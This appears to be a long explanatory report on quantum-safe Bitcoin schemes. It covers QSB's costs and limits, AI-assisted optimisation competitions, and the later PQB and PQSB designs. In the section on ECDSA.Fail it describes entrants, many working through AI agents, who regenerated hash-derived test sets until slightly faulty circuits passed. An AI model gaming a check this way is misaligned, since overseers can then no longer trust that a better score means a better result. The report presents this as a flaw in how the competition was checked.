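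The owner of a QSB output can make only one payment from it and has to get that payment right the first time. The sender of an ordinary payment can speed it up by signing a replacement with a higher fee. In QSB, the owner would have to pay for all the searches again. The replacement would also reveal a second set of secrets, which would help a thief who had seen both sets. In *BIP 360*, Beast, Heilman and Duke (2024) raise the same problem with one-time signatures in general and consider them a significant loss of security for everyday users.

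For a similar reason, QSB cannot be used on the Lightning Network. Two people who open a Lightning channel lock coins in a shared output. Each time they agree on a new way to divide the coins, they sign a new payment from that output, and they normally send only the last one to the blockchain. A one-time signature cannot safely sign more than one of these payments, and with QSB each update would need hours of computing.

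QSB would also take up too much of the blockchain if many people used it. Old-style transactions can fill at most about a million bytes of a block. Creating and spending the test output took 11,528 bytes, so a block containing nothing else could hold about 86 such pairs, or roughly 12,000 a day worldwide. This limit comes from the size of the locking script, so cheaper computing would not change it.

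### Coins whose keys are already exposed

Ivezic (2026), in *First Quantum-Safe Bitcoin Transaction*, contrasted the one protected transaction with roughly six million bitcoin that remain unprotected. Several organisations have estimated how many coins have public keys that an attacker could already look up:

- Milton and Shikhelman's figure, from May 2025, was about 6.26 million bitcoin.
- Project Eleven, a company that works on the quantum threat to cryptocurrencies, estimated roughly 6.9 million, about a third of the supply, according to cryptonewz (2026). This includes about a million bitcoin that probably belong to Satoshi Nakamoto.
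- Glassnode, which analyses blockchain data, put the number at 6.04 million in May 2026, or 30.2% of all bitcoin issued so far. Gizmodo valued those coins at about $483 billion.
- An independent board that advises Coinbase on quantum computing estimated roughly 7 million in June 2026, according to Le.

The estimates differ by less than a million bitcoin, and different ways of counting reused addresses could explain much of that. All of them may be somewhat low, because a count based on the blockchain alone would miss public keys that owners reveal elsewhere. Beast and colleagues point out that owners can do this by sharing an "extended public key", which lets an outside service list all of a wallet's addresses.

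An owner who still has the private key can move coins with an exposed public key into a QSB output now, because no one can yet derive a private key from a public key. The new output depends on new secrets, so the old key cannot spend it. Once a capable quantum computer exists, its operator could take the exposed coins before their owner moves them. StarkWare's warning that QSB would not help an address whose public key was exposed before the owner sent the protective transaction applies from that point. Le writes that QSB cannot protect coins with visible keys at all, which is too broad.

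Waiting is also risky for owners whose keys are still hidden. According to Gizmodo, the transfer into a QSB output is an ordinary payment, which an attacker with a fast enough machine could intercept. Sending the transfer privately to a miner, as QSB requires anyway, would keep the key out of public view until the block appeared, but the owner would have to trust the miner not to steal the coins or leak the key.

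Neither QSB nor any other new kind of output can protect coins whose private keys are lost, because nobody can move those coins. The keys to much of the bitcoin from Nakamoto's time may be lost.

### Why StarkWare still wants a soft fork

Levy and Eli Ben-Sasson, StarkWare's chief executive, both want Bitcoin to change its rules. Ben-Sasson compared QSB to a lifeboat and said its main value for now was "psychological reassurance", because it showed that methods of securing Bitcoin exist. But in the same announcement he said Bitcoin could become quantum-secure "even without a fork". A method with room for only 12,000 payments a day cannot secure the whole network, though it may be enough for a few large holders.

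StarkWare also has a use for QSB if no soft fork comes. Ur Rehman reports that the company is exploring QSB for bridges to strkBTC, its version of bitcoin on its Starknet network. QSB's lower collision resistance would matter more in a bridge than in an ordinary payment.

The best-known proposal for a soft fork is BIP-360, which was in the official repository of Bitcoin proposals by February 2026 and is still a draft. StarkWare has publicised the role of a co-author from the company, but the current text lists Hunter Beast, Ethan Heilman and Isabel Foxen Duke as its authors, not Levy.

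BIP-360 would add a modified form of Taproot output called Pay-to-Merkle-Root. The owner of a Taproot output can spend it by signing with a key whose public half is visible in the output, or by revealing one of several scripts prepared in advance and meeting its conditions. A quantum attacker would use the visible key, so BIP-360 removes the first option. The new output contains only a 32-byte hash, the Merkle root. The owner's software computes it by hashing the scripts and then combining the hashes in pairs until one is left. To spend the coins, the owner reveals a script and the few hashes that nodes need to recompute the root.

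This is far cheaper than QSB, because the simplest payment would need no search and just 37 bytes more than a Taproot payment signed with the visible key. Owners would lose a little privacy, because every payment would show that the output had a script behind it. *Bitcoin and quantum a roadmap* (Narula, 2026) calls this loss annoying but reasonable, because owners could leave their coins alone for years without worrying about quantum computers.

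But on its own, BIP-360 protects less than QSB does. It adds no new signature method, so an attacker who could derive a private key within minutes could still steal a payment that is waiting to be confirmed. Beast and colleagues accept this because they think the first quantum computers able to derive keys will probably be too slow for such attacks. Babbush and colleagues' later estimate of about nine minutes per key makes that assumption less safe, at least if the first machines are superconducting.

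The longer-term case for BIP-360 is that it prepares Bitcoin for quantum-safe signatures. The new outputs would use tapscript, the newest version of Bitcoin's script language. Tapscript has spare commands that a later soft fork could turn into new signature checks. Older formats that hide the public key do not support it.

Work on a suitable signature method is at an earlier stage. One candidate, SHRINCS, is built from hash functions. EconoTimes' *Blockstream Update Highlights SHRINCS Draft on Bitcoin-Dev Mailing List* (2026) reports that its working group sent a draft to the Bitcoin developers' mailing list on 26 August, the day of the QSB payment. A draft security analysis followed in November. It covers the size of the signatures and the records a wallet must keep between signatures, according to CoinLab's *SHRINCS researchers publish draft post-quantum security analysis* (2026). The researchers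 warn that the scheme needs more independent review and is not ready for use. A formal proposal for SHRINCS+, another name for the signature work, is not due until 2027.

In July, nine institutions, including BlackRock, Coinbase and Strategy, pledged $15 million over three years for work on Bitcoin's security, starting with post-quantum cryptography. Each institution decides separately how to spend its share.

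Money will not settle what to do about owners who never move their coins. BIP-361, another draft, would have the network stop accepting the old signatures after a long notice period, freezing any coins left in vulnerable outputs. A freeze would keep those coins from going to whoever first built a capable quantum computer, but some of the owners may still have their keys and would lose their money through a rule change. Matt Corallo, who proposed the 2019 clean-up of Bitcoin's old scripts, wants as many coins as possible to move early, so that the community is less likely to feel "the need to fork to burn coins". Corallo has also described a later soft fork that would disable the vulnerable ways of spending once the threat became serious enough.

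A freeze could affect QSB users too, because a QSB locking script still runs Bitcoin's ordinary ECDSA checks. If the new rules rejected every such check, nobody could spend from a QSB output. Unless the rules made an exception, QSB users would have to move their coins again before the deadline.

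## How the September competition was run and what its cost figure measures

The Quantum-Safe Bitcoin Optimization Challenge opened on 16 September 2026, three weeks after the first QSB payment. Developers and researchers could enter, as could AI agents, meaning language models that write, run and revise code over many steps with little or no human input. The organisers set two computing tasks, presumably the pinning search and the digest search, and scored them separately.

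Eigen Labs had recently run an open challenge to shrink the quantum circuits for a key operation in an attack on Bitcoin and Ethereum. More than 100 people contributed, including some from StarkWare, according to The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026), which appeared six days before the QSB competition opened.

By 23 September, StarkWare had counted 62 accepted improvements, which were entries that passed the organisers' checks and beat the previous best score. It put the computing cost of a payment at under $67. The next day, *Por qué se abarata la protección de Bitcoin ante la amenaza cuántica* (2026), an article on the Argentine business news site iProUP, gave the cost as $66. The two figures may be the same number rounded differently.

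iProUP also reports what the benchmark measured. The tests ran on one RTX 4090, a graphics card that Nvidia sells mainly to gamers. At the start, the card checked 146 million candidates per second, and the entries made it about six times as fast, which would be roughly 880 million.

Sixty-two improvements in a week is about one every two hours and forty minutes. Most were probably small. If they were split evenly between the two tasks, each would have had 31, and 31 successive speed gains of 6% would make a task about six times as fast.

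### Scoring a search that rarely succeeds

The competition measured how many candidates a program checked per second, which requires only a short run. Timing each program until it found an answer would not have worked. At the starting speed, an average search would take one RTX 4090 about 134 hours, or five and a half days. The time would also depend heavily on luck, so a slow program could easily beat a fast one.

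In a speed test, a program that skipped part of the calculation or overlooked some valid answers would appear faster without being any more useful. Speed scores therefore mean little unless the organisers check for this, for example by giving the program candidates whose results they already know, or by making the target easier so that answers turn up often.

Measurements also vary slightly from run to run, so if a new entry needs only to beat the best score so far, a program no better than the leader will sometimes win by chance. This could inflate the number of accepted improvements but would hardly affect the final speed. The best score is a single measurement, so it can be too high only by that measurement's error, and an error of a few percent is small compared with a sixfold gain.

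### From speed to dollars

The average computing cost of a QSB payment is

C = p × (N₁/R₁ + N₂/R₂ + N₃/R₃),

where p is the price of one GPU-hour. The three fractions stand for the pinning search and the two rounds of the digest search. In each, N is the average number of attempts needed and R is the number that one GPU makes per hour.

Better code raises R but does not change N. Kearney's view in April that nothing could lower the cost was right about N, but R could still be raised substantially.

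TMGM's *StarkWare executive introduces Quantum-Safe Bitcoin to combat future computational threats* reports Levy's estimate that optimised code could make tens to hundreds of millions of attempts per second, depending on the hardware. An average search takes about 980 GPU-hours at 20 million attempts per second and 98 at 200 million.

The benchmark's starting speed is hard to reconcile with the computing time reported for the August payment. At 146 million attempts per second, the three searches would take about 400 GPU-hours on average, but StarkWare says the payment took about 3,100. At that speed, the chance of the searches taking that long through bad luck alone is less than one in ten million.

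The most likely explanation is that 146 million was the speed of the pinning search and that the digest search is much slower. Pinning leaves the long locking script unchanged, while each digest attempt changes the script text that the GPU has to hash. This fits QRL's April account of where most of the cost lies.

On this reading, and assuming average luck in August, pinning took only about 134 of the 3,100 GPU-hours, so making it six times as fast would save around $12 of the $320. Nearly all the remaining saving would have to come from the digest search, which would now run almost five times as fast as in August. This would also explain why the estimated cost fell by a factor of 4.8 when the reported speed rose by a factor of six. A sixfold gain in every search would have cut the $320 to about $53.

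The August payment may also have used slower graphics cards than the benchmark, or the competition may have started from better code than Levy and Giladi had in August. In either case, the entries would not account for all of the fall from $320 to $67. The figure of 146 million may also have applied to all three searches. The improved code would then need only about 67 GPU-hours per payment, and a cost of $66 would imply a rental price of about a dollar an hour, nearly ten times the price behind the $320.

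Faster code also helps thieves, but not enough to make theft practical. Making each attempt six times as fast is equivalent to removing about 2.6 of QSB's 118 bits of security. A billion graphics cards, each making 880 million attempts per second, would still need about 12 billion years to carry out an attack.

### Ten cents an hour

The $320 figure is based on a very low rental price of 10.3 cents per GPU-hour. An RTX 4090 can draw up to 450 watts, so at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity alone could cost nearly 7 cents an hour, leaving the owner less than 4 cents for the card, the building and the network connection. Such prices are possible where electricity is cheap or owners have idle machines, but a payer could not count on renting a hundred cards at that price on any given day.

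The April estimate appears to have assumed a much higher price per GPU-hour. The pinning search that yyctrader described used RTX PRO 6000 cards, which are larger and newer than the RTX 4090. If each digest round had taken the same 48 GPU-hours as the pinning search, a payment would have needed 144 GPU-hours, and the repository's estimate of $75 to $150 would come to between 52 cents and $1.04 per GPU-hour. Some of the difference comes from the hardware, since a faster card costs more to rent. A faster card also does more work in an hour, so comparing GPU-hours on different cards can be misleading.

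At 10.3 cents per GPU-hour, $66 buys about 640 GPU-hours. The table shows what the August payment and a payment with the improved code would cost at other prices.

| Price per GPU-hour | August payment (3,100 GPU-hours) | Improved code (about 640 GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | $155 | $32 |
| 10.3 cents | $320 | $66 |
| 20 cents | $620 | $128 |
| 50 cents | $1,550 | $320 |
| $1 | $3,100 | $640 |

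At a rental price of 50 cents an hour, a payment made with the improved code would cost as much as StarkWare says the August payment did. The percentage saved is the same in every row, as long as both columns use the same price, so the 79% figure, unlike the $67, does not depend on the rental price.

The saving in time doesn't depend on the rental price either. A hundred cards would finish a search of 640 GPU-hours in a little over six hours, compared with about 31 hours for a search of 3,100. Someone with a single card would wait about 27 days instead of 129. A shorter search also leaves less time for mining fees to rise after pinning has fixed the payment's fee.

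### The choice of baseline

The 79% fall, to $67, is measured from StarkWare's September figure of $320. In August the company gave a range of $150 to $200, which CoinMarketCap's *StarkWare Tests Quantum-Resistant BTC Transaction on Bitcoin Mainnet* also reported. The fall would be 55% from $150 and about two-thirds from $200.

The fall would be only 11% if measured from $75, the bottom of the April range. That comparison is probably unfair to the competition, because the April estimate came before anyone had finished a digest search and may have left out part of the work. But the estimate more than doubled before it fell, so anyone who read in April that a payment would cost $75 to $150 could reasonably wonder in September how AI had helped to cut the cost by 79% to $67.

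Another problem with using $320, even if it is exactly right, is that it is the cost of one payment, whereas a cost calculated from benchmark speeds is an average. Adding several searches together evens out only a little of the luck in each one. If the two digest rounds account for nearly all the work, about 9% of payments will cost more than twice the average and about 26% will cost less than half.

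A $320 payment would fall within the middle 80% of outcomes if the average cost with the August software were anywhere from $165 to $1,200, so the true saving could be anywhere from 59% to 94%. Comparing the speeds of the August code and the improved code on the same card would remove this uncertainty, because speed doesn't depend on when a search happens to find an answer. The sixfold gain that iProUP reports comes from this kind of comparison, though it may cover only one of the two tasks.

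The paper on the earlier Eigen Labs challenge contains a more careful baseline comparison. The challenge's circuits looked smaller than Google's, but Google had used different interfaces and accounting conventions. According to The Block, the paper presented the comparison as numerical context and did not claim that the new circuit had formally outperformed Google's. The fall from $320 to $67 deserves similar caution.

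### Costs outside the estimate

The $67 covers only computing. With the August payment's mining fees of about $28 included, the total falls from about $348 to $95, a drop of 73%. Faster code does not lower the fees. They were 8% of the total in August and would now be about 30%, so further improvements to the code will have a smaller effect on what a payer spends.

The estimate also leaves out the cost of finding the improvements. Entrants paid for AI models and for graphics cards to test their code, including for attempts that failed, and some also spent their own time. These are one-off costs, and anyone can now benefit from the results if the improved code is public, but QSB has very few users to spread the costs across. By StarkWare's figures, the improvements save about $250 per payment. If the entrants had spent a hypothetical $10,000 in total, it would take 40 payments to recover the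 money.

Renting a hundred cards also costs more than the benchmark's running time, multiplied by a hundred, would suggest. The payer has to set up the machines, divide the candidates among them and replace any that fail. Cards may sit idle between searches while the rent continues. Code that entrants tuned for an RTX 4090 may also gain less speed on whatever cards are available.

As far as is publicly known, no payment built with the improved code has been mined yet. Such a payment would show that the faster programs work together and produce a transaction that Bitcoin accepts. It would be weaker evidence about the cost, because even if the average is $67, roughly one payment in eleven would cost more than $134 by chance. Confirming the estimate would take a series of payments, with their rental bills.

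## How much of the work AI agents did

Decrypt reported that AI models led the leaderboards of the QSB competition. iProUP credited AI with cutting the cost by up to 79%, but later in the same article reported only that entrants had used AI tools to develop many of the 62 proposed optimisations. It remains unclear how many of the optimisations involved AI, which models led, which of the two computing tasks they led, and how the organisers decided that an entry was a model's work.

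The public record of the QSB competition has too little detail to show how much of the work AI agents did. A model's name at the top of a leaderboard could mean that an agent worked alone, deciding what to try and submitting the result. It could also mean that a person set the goal and stepped in when progress stopped, while the agent wrote and tested the code, or that a programmer wrote most of the code and asked a model for help with parts of it. Two similar competitions from earlier in 2026 left more evidence of how the work was divided.

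### What a leaderboard credit means

One of them was ECDSA.Fail, the Eigen Labs challenge to shrink a quantum circuit. According to Long, Pender and colleagues' *ECDSA.Fail* (2026), each accepted entry joined the public record with the participant's name and a "declared AI model". The other was better.codes, a competition in mathematical proof that the Ethereum Foundation built with a company called zkSecurity and with Yukon, apparently the same Yukon Research that helped to run the QSB competition. The Ethereum Foundation's launch announcement, *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026), promises credit to "the solver and the AI model used".

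If the QSB leaderboards had the same format, AI models would have appeared at the top whenever the leading entrants had used one. Decrypt's report would then be accurate, but it could describe any of the three ways of working. Entrants also choose what to declare. Some participants in ECDSA.Fail had models from different companies review one another's conclusions, which a single model name would not show.

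Finishing first means less in this kind of competition than in a race, because an entrant can take the leading program, make it slightly faster and submit it. The new leader then includes everyone's earlier gains. If the sixfold gain on the QSB benchmark came in equal steps of about 6%, the model credited with the winning entry contributed only the last step.

### People and agents in ECDSA.Fail

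Much of the computation in Shor's algorithm goes into adding points on the elliptic curve. On 30 May 2026, Eigen Labs opened ECDSA.Fail, a challenge to design a quantum circuit that does this step with fewer resources. The score was the number of logical qubits (reliable qubits, each built from many physical ones) multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates, the operations that account for much of the running time. Lower scores were better. By 26 July, more than 100 participants and their agents had cut the score by 86%, from 10.75 billion to 1.496 billion, and a later entry reached 1.259 billion.

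Participants could edit the circuit by hand or leave that to an agent, but Long and colleagues write that people "generally remained outside the implementation loop". People chose what kind of circuit to pursue, allocated the computing, supplied expert knowledge and judged whether a better score reflected a real improvement. The agents searched the literature, wrote and tested the changes, and traced the causes of failures. Some participants had a coordinating agent give several worker agents one idea each and collect their findings. Others had research agents run experiments that needed little computing, and an engineering agent turn the promising ones into clean code. Participants also used a few commands in standard coding tools that keep an agent going through repeated cycles with little supervision, with checkpoints for redirecting or ending a stalled search.

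In ECDSA.Fail, then, a person usually directed the agents, often without supervising them closely. The QSB competition probably worked in much the same way, since it shared an organiser with ECDSA.Fail, set a similar task and opened less than four months after it. This is an inference, and some QSB entrants may have written their code by hand or let an agent work entirely on its own.

Human direction was sometimes decisive. Participants told agents to rebuild a whole section of the circuit even though the score would get worse before it got better. An agent that kept only the changes that improved the score would have abandoned the rebuild at the first step.

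Most entries were much smaller in scope. Long and colleagues sorted 400 accepted entries by the main change each one made. In 244 of them, or 61%, the entrant had removed redundant operations or trimmed calculations to the digits that mattered. Only two entries replaced an underlying algorithm. The count doesn't measure how much each change lowered the score, and a few structural changes lowered it disproportionately.

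One of the most important of those changes came from human researchers outside the competition. Tanuj Khattar of Google Quantum AI and colleagues had published the basic design in 2025, for a different purpose. In early June 2026, days after ECDSA.Fail opened, André Schrottenloher published a version adapted to elliptic curves. No entry had used the design before then, although Khattar's paper had been public for months. Once the adapted version was published, agents quickly built, tested and refined it. Long and colleagues don't conclude that the models were incapable of connecting the design to elliptic curves themselves, since few people had joined by early June and participants had not yet built good tools for searching the literature.

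Agents had a larger part in a later change. After the July cut-off, a participant's agents helped combine two existing ideas into a new kind of circuit, which lowered the score by another 16%. Long and colleagues call improvements like this "agent-identified", a term that covers anything agents found, adapted, combined or developed while working with people. It does not mean that an agent invented the idea on its own.

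### No comparison without AI

Neither competition had a control group. Participants in ECDSA.Fail chose their own tools, starting points and budgets, and no one was assigned to work without AI. Long and colleagues therefore make no claim about how far the same people would have got without it. No human-only comparison is known for the QSB competition either.

The record of failures is also incomplete. By the cut-off, participants had sent 826 entries to ECDSA.Fail. The system accepted 412, rejected 253 and listed 161 as failed. But most failed experiments were never submitted. An agent might have tried five or five hundred ideas on its owner's computer for each one it submitted, so we can't work out the success rate or the cost of an improvement from the public figures.

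The closest thing to a human benchmark is the earlier work of small teams of specialists. The circuit Google described in March scored about 2.99 billion, and Schrottenloher's best was close to that. ECDSA.Fail started from a much weaker circuit, which the entrants improved roughly sevenfold. The first factor of 3.6 only brought them level with Google, and the remaining factor of two took them past it. Halving the specialists' score within two months was still a substantial achievement. But the comparison doesn't cleanly separate human work from AI work, because the entrants had Schrottenloher's design to build on and the specialists may have used AI themselves.

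The factor of two also shrinks in a fairer comparison. The competition simplified one of the circuit's inputs, but a full attack of the kind Google analysed would have to handle a harder form of it. When Long and colleagues adapted the best July circuit to that form, its score rose to about 1.96 billion, roughly a third below Google's instead of half.

Eli Ben-Sasson, StarkWare's chief executive, drew a much bolder conclusion from the halved score. He told The Block that "every timeline anyone has quoted you for Q-Day needs to be cut too". Q-Day is the day when a quantum computer can break today's cryptography. A circuit that needs fewer resources does mean that a less powerful machine could break it. But forecasts of Q-Day also depend on how fast engineers can build reliable qubits, which ECDSA.Fail did not speed up. The circuits cover one step of Shor's algorithm and leave out the resources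 needed to correct physical errors. Several StarkWare employees co-wrote the paper, and an earlier Q-Day would make QSB more valuable.

A weak starting point may also have made the QSB result look more impressive. The entrants began with code for a five-month-old design, and Linus had expected large gains from optimising the similar Binohash program. An experienced GPU programmer might have found much of the sixfold gain without AI, though perhaps not in a week.

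### Why the tasks suited agents

The three competitions have the same basic design. Each uses a numerical score, so an agent can quickly find out whether a change has helped. Each checks entries automatically, which matters because agents produce more failed changes than a person could review. Each also publishes accepted entries, so that the next entrant starts from the best result so far.

| | ECDSA.Fail | better.codes | QSB competition |
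|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 30 May 2026 | 20 August 2026 | 16 September 2026 |
| Aim | A cheaper circuit for one step of a quantum attack | A higher proven level of security for hash-based proofs | Faster searches for a QSB payment |
| Automatic check | 9,024 test inputs for each circuit | The proof assistant Lean checks every step | Speed on one RTX 4090, with checks by the organisers |
| Reported result | Score down 86% in eight weeks | Unclear | Speed up about sixfold in a week |
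| Credit | Participant and declared model | Solver and model used | Unclear |

Public entries were especially useful when progress stalled. In ECDSA.Fail, the person who ended a plateau was often not the one who had made the previous advance, and sometimes had just joined. Participants also kept notes on failed ideas and the assumptions behind them, so that agents could avoid repeating those ideas or retry them after the circuit changed.

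Long and colleagues suggest that, for this task, letting an agent test its ideas repeatedly may help more than teaching a model a fixed procedure. They cite one participant who used the scoring program to generate examples of good small circuits and trained a model on them. The model's results levelled off, and neither a larger model nor more reasoning improved them further.

An automatic check is only as good as its design, and the one in ECDSA.Fail had a loophole. The system derived each circuit's 9,024 test inputs from a hash of the submitted file, so that nobody could tailor a circuit to tests known in advance. But an entrant could alter a part of the file that had no effect on the circuit, get a new set of tests, and repeat this until a slightly faulty circuit passed. The best circuit at the cut-off made no errors in its official test. On 100,000 independent inputs, it failed in 0.192%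 of cases. The chance that such a circuit would pass 9,024 randomly chosen tests is

(1 − 0.00192)⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸,

or about one in 34 million, so somebody had almost certainly searched for a favourable set.

The practice was common. Of the 400 entries that Long and colleagues classified, 19 changed nothing of substance except the test set, and about half of the entries they audited combined a new test set with a real change. The practice had little effect on the main result, because allowing for the failures raises the best July score only from 1.496 billion to 1.499 billion. But because of it, people still had to judge whether a better score meant a better circuit.

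### A stricter check in better.codes

Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. It accepts a theorem only if the proof covers every case, so a false claim can't be accepted just because it happened to pass some tests.

The theorem in better.codes concerns SNARKs, short proofs that a computer has done a calculation correctly. StarkWare's STARKs are closely related. In hash-based SNARKs, the prover encodes the calculation as a long table of values, using a Reed–Solomon code, and the verifier checks a few entries at random. A cheat who alters the calculation produces a table far from any valid encoding, so the check will probably expose it, but it is difficult to determine how probable this is. Systems now in use aim for 128 bits of security, but the full 128 bits depend on conjectures that mathematicians had not proved when the competition opened.

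Entrants try to close that gap for one case, which the organisers call koalaIRS12. They use their own agents to prove a lower limit on its security, measured in bits, and each accepted proof has to raise the limit further towards 128. Before Lean checks a proof, another program confirms that the theorem is the one the organisers specified, so entrants can't substitute an easier one. The organisers also publish useful intermediate results, including proofs that a particular approach cannot work. It is unclear how far the limit has risen since August, so for now better.codes shows more about how to set up such a competition than about what agents can achieve in one.

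### What the results say about AI in cryptography

The QSB competition tested programming more than cryptography. Levy had already designed the scheme, and the entrants made its searches run faster on a graphics card. The scoring did not test whether QSB would withstand a quantum computer, which depends on the argument behind the 118-bit figure. A faster program has no bearing on that argument. ECDSA.Fail was closer to cryptography research, because its entrants had to redesign a circuit for an attack. A proof that reached 128 bits in better.codes would be closer still.

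AI has produced more striking results in cryptography outside leaderboard competitions. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed quantum-resistant signature method. According to LCX, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes industry news, the attack halves HAWK's effective key strength but does not affect the signatures that Bitcoin uses today. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, and the model found a weakness that experts had missed in two rounds of review over two years. That is a different kind of achievement from improving a known score, so the speed of a GPU program is a poor guide to the limits of what AI can do in this field.

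ECDSA.Fail reduced the estimated computing needed to attack Bitcoin's signatures, while the QSB competition reduced the computing needed for a defence. Eigen Labs helped to organise both, and StarkWare employees took part in ECDSA.Fail and organised the QSB competition. Bitcoin owners can use the faster QSB code now, if it is public, but nobody can use the more efficient attack circuit until a large enough quantum computer exists. The improved attack does not weaken QSB, so it mainly gives owners of ordinary bitcoin a reason to move their coins sooner.

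Eigen Labs deliberately made every accepted attack circuit in its competition public. Google had withheld its own circuits in March, and Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* urged other research teams to withhold theirs. Google had instead published a proof and released software for checking it, which Eigen Labs used to score the competition.

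Long and colleagues argue that openness lets others reproduce the work, helps people assess the risk and encourages a timely move to post-quantum cryptography. However, a future attacker could start from the same circuits as everyone else. A competition of this kind could not easily have followed Google's advice, because the entrants needed to see one another's circuits to improve them. Relations with Google seem to have stayed friendly, since Khattar and Craig Gidney, both of Google Quantum AI, reviewed drafts of the paper.

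## The cheaper designs published in December 2026

In the first week of December 2026, two teams published designs that do the same job as QSB with far less computing. Fireblocks, which supplies software that institutions use to store and transfer digital assets, released Post-Quantum Bitcoin (PQB) on 1 December. Espresso Systems, a blockchain company, published PQSB three days later. Both designs work under Bitcoin's existing rules and use hash-based one-time signatures.

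### Fireblocks' PQB

Oren Yomtov, who leads blockchain research at Fireblocks, designed PQB. Like QSB, it builds on Binohash, Linus's way of getting a digest of a payment out of Bitcoin's signature checks. The payer's computer has to solve three puzzles. Fireblocks estimates that this takes eight hours on one RTX 4090, the graphics card model used in the September benchmark, and costs about $3. The company puts the cost for QSB at $59, according to CoinLab's *Fireblocks* (2026).

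PQB's locking script is also less than half as long as QSB's, at 4,696 bytes against 9,923, which would lower the mining fee. In July, the sender paid 30,000 satoshis to create the QSB output, or about $18 at early December's price of roughly $60,000 per bitcoin. At the same rate per byte, the fee for PQB would be about $9. That is still three times the estimated computing cost, so a PQB user would probably spend more on mining fees than on renting the graphics card.

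Fireblocks puts the work of stealing the coins at 2¹²⁸ steps for an ordinary computer, about a thousand times QSB's 2¹¹⁸, and at 2⁶⁴ with Grover's algorithm, which by the same rough count matches NIST's lowest category of post-quantum security. The Grover figure is below the 69 bits that QRL gave for QSB, although PQB is the stronger design against ordinary computers. Halving QSB's 118 bits would give 59, so QRL must have counted work that the halving leaves out, and the two Grover figures can't be used to rank the designs.

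Each PQB payment also needs a standard ECDSA signature. If the hash-based part had a flaw, a thief without a quantum computer would still need the owner's private key. This is a useful safeguard for new code, but it doesn't help an owner if a bug makes their coins impossible to spend. Nobody has audited the code, and Fireblocks warns in its security notice that the code is not meant to hold real funds.

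Payers can send PQB transactions to MARA through Slipstream, as Levy and Giladi did with the first QSB payment. Fireblocks has released a technical paper, a website for looking up PQB transactions, and the code, which its licence lets anyone reuse. It is unclear whether anyone has had a complete PQB payment mined.

### How much cheaper PQB is

Fireblocks' figure of $3 for eight GPU-hours works out to 37.5 cents per GPU-hour, more than three and a half times the 10.3 cents behind StarkWare's September figures. A PQB payment would cost 82 cents at StarkWare's price. The improved QSB code needs about 640 GPU-hours per payment if StarkWare's cost figures all use the same rental price, so each payment would cost about $240 at Fireblocks' price.

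Fireblocks' $59 figure for QSB does not quite match either account. At 37.5 cents an hour, $59 would pay for about 157 GPU-hours, a quarter of the 640. Fireblocks may have taken the figure from later competition results, since it is only slightly below the $66 that iProUP reported in September. If so, it probably still assumes about 10 cents an hour, and QSB would need around 570 GPU-hours. PQB would then use about one-seventieth of QSB's computing, and the twentyfold saving would be an underestimate because it compares costs based on two different rental prices.

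Alternatively, Fireblocks may have calculated QSB's cost at its own rental price, using faster code than StarkWare's figures imply. Twentyfold would then be a fair comparison of the computing the two designs need. PQB's advantage would be smallest, about eightfold, if the benchmark's final speed applied to all three QSB searches, because a QSB payment would then need only 67 GPU-hours.

The published numbers are therefore consistent with a cost reduction of anywhere from about eightfold to eightyfold. Fireblocks' claim is plausible, but the company is promoting the cheaper design.

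PQB's search time also depends on luck. If the eight hours on one card is an average and the three puzzles are equally hard, about 6% of payments would take more than sixteen hours.

### Espresso's PQSB

Espresso's chief executive is Ben Fisch, a professor at Yale, and its chief scientist is Benedikt Bünz, a professor at New York University. In their design, the owner first moves coins into a special address called a vault. Before the owner can spend them, the owner's computer must search for the answer to a puzzle that depends on the exact transaction. As in PQB, the payment also carries an ordinary signature, so a thief would have to defeat both the puzzle and the signature. Each payment needs its own vault.

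Espresso Systems' public code repository, *PQSB*, covers two versions with very different practical limits. Payments in the first are nonstandard and have to go directly to a miner. Espresso ran it five times on an M3 MacBook Pro, using a local test network, and the puzzle took 17 seconds on average. Stone (2026), in *Quantum-Resistant Bitcoin in 20 Seconds, With One Catch*, gives the signing time as about 20 seconds.

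Ordinary nodes will relay payments made with the second version, so any miner can include them. This removes one of QSB's main practical weaknesses, its dependence on a company such as MARA. Espresso tested this version on the live Bitcoin network, and solving the puzzle took 147 seconds on an RTX 5090, a newer and more powerful card than the RTX 4090.

Popular accounts combined the best parts of the two results. Crypto Briefing reported in a headline on 5 December that the professors had sent a quantum-resistant transaction from a laptop. But the 17-second laptop runs took place on a test network, and the 147-second live test used a desktop graphics card.

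### What the 17 and 147 seconds leave out

Five runs are too few to estimate the average precisely. If the puzzle is a single search with a small, fixed chance of success per attempt, an average of 17 seconds over five runs gives an 80% confidence interval of about 11 to 35 seconds for the true average. Even 35 seconds would be quick.

The laptop timing also leaves out the wait for the chosen miner to win a block. A miner with 5% of the network's computing power wins one about every 200 minutes on average, so the wait could easily be hundreds of times longer than the time needed to solve the puzzle. The owner must first fund the vault with a separate transaction and wait for the network to record it.

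The 147 seconds comes from one live test, so it is an even weaker guide to the average. On the same assumption, the true average could be as short as about one minute or as long as 23. Stone also reports much shorter times for the relayed version at its default strength, about one second on a high-end Nvidia card and 73 seconds on the M3 laptop's graphics chip. Bad luck can't explain a search that takes 147 times the average, so the live test presumably used a harder puzzle than the default. The live test's security level therefore probably doesn't apply to the one-second figure.

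Those default times give a rough idea of how much computing relaying takes. The Nvidia card was about 73 times as fast as the laptop, so the puzzle from the live test might have taken the laptop three hours. The direct version took the same kind of laptop 17 seconds and has a higher security level.

The computing costs almost nothing in either version. At a dollar an hour, 147 seconds on a graphics card costs about four cents. Espresso put the network fees for its test at about $2. The relayed payment takes up around 1,100 virtual bytes, Bitcoin's unit of block space, which counts some signature data at a discount. The fee works out at about three satoshis per virtual byte, close to the rate for creating the QSB output in July. A payer using PQSB would therefore save more by waiting for low network fees than by finding faster code.

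### What the security levels mean

Espresso reports 124 bits of security for the direct version and a target of 88 bits for the relayed one. Both figures apply to an attacker who acts after the owner sends the payment and before the network confirms it. Until the owner sends the payment, the one-time secrets are private, and coins waiting in a vault have about 150 bits of security. The 118 bits that Unchained reported for QSB also applies to an attacker who has seen the owner's payment, so it should be compared with the 124 and 88 bits. No published QSB figure is comparable to the 150 bits.

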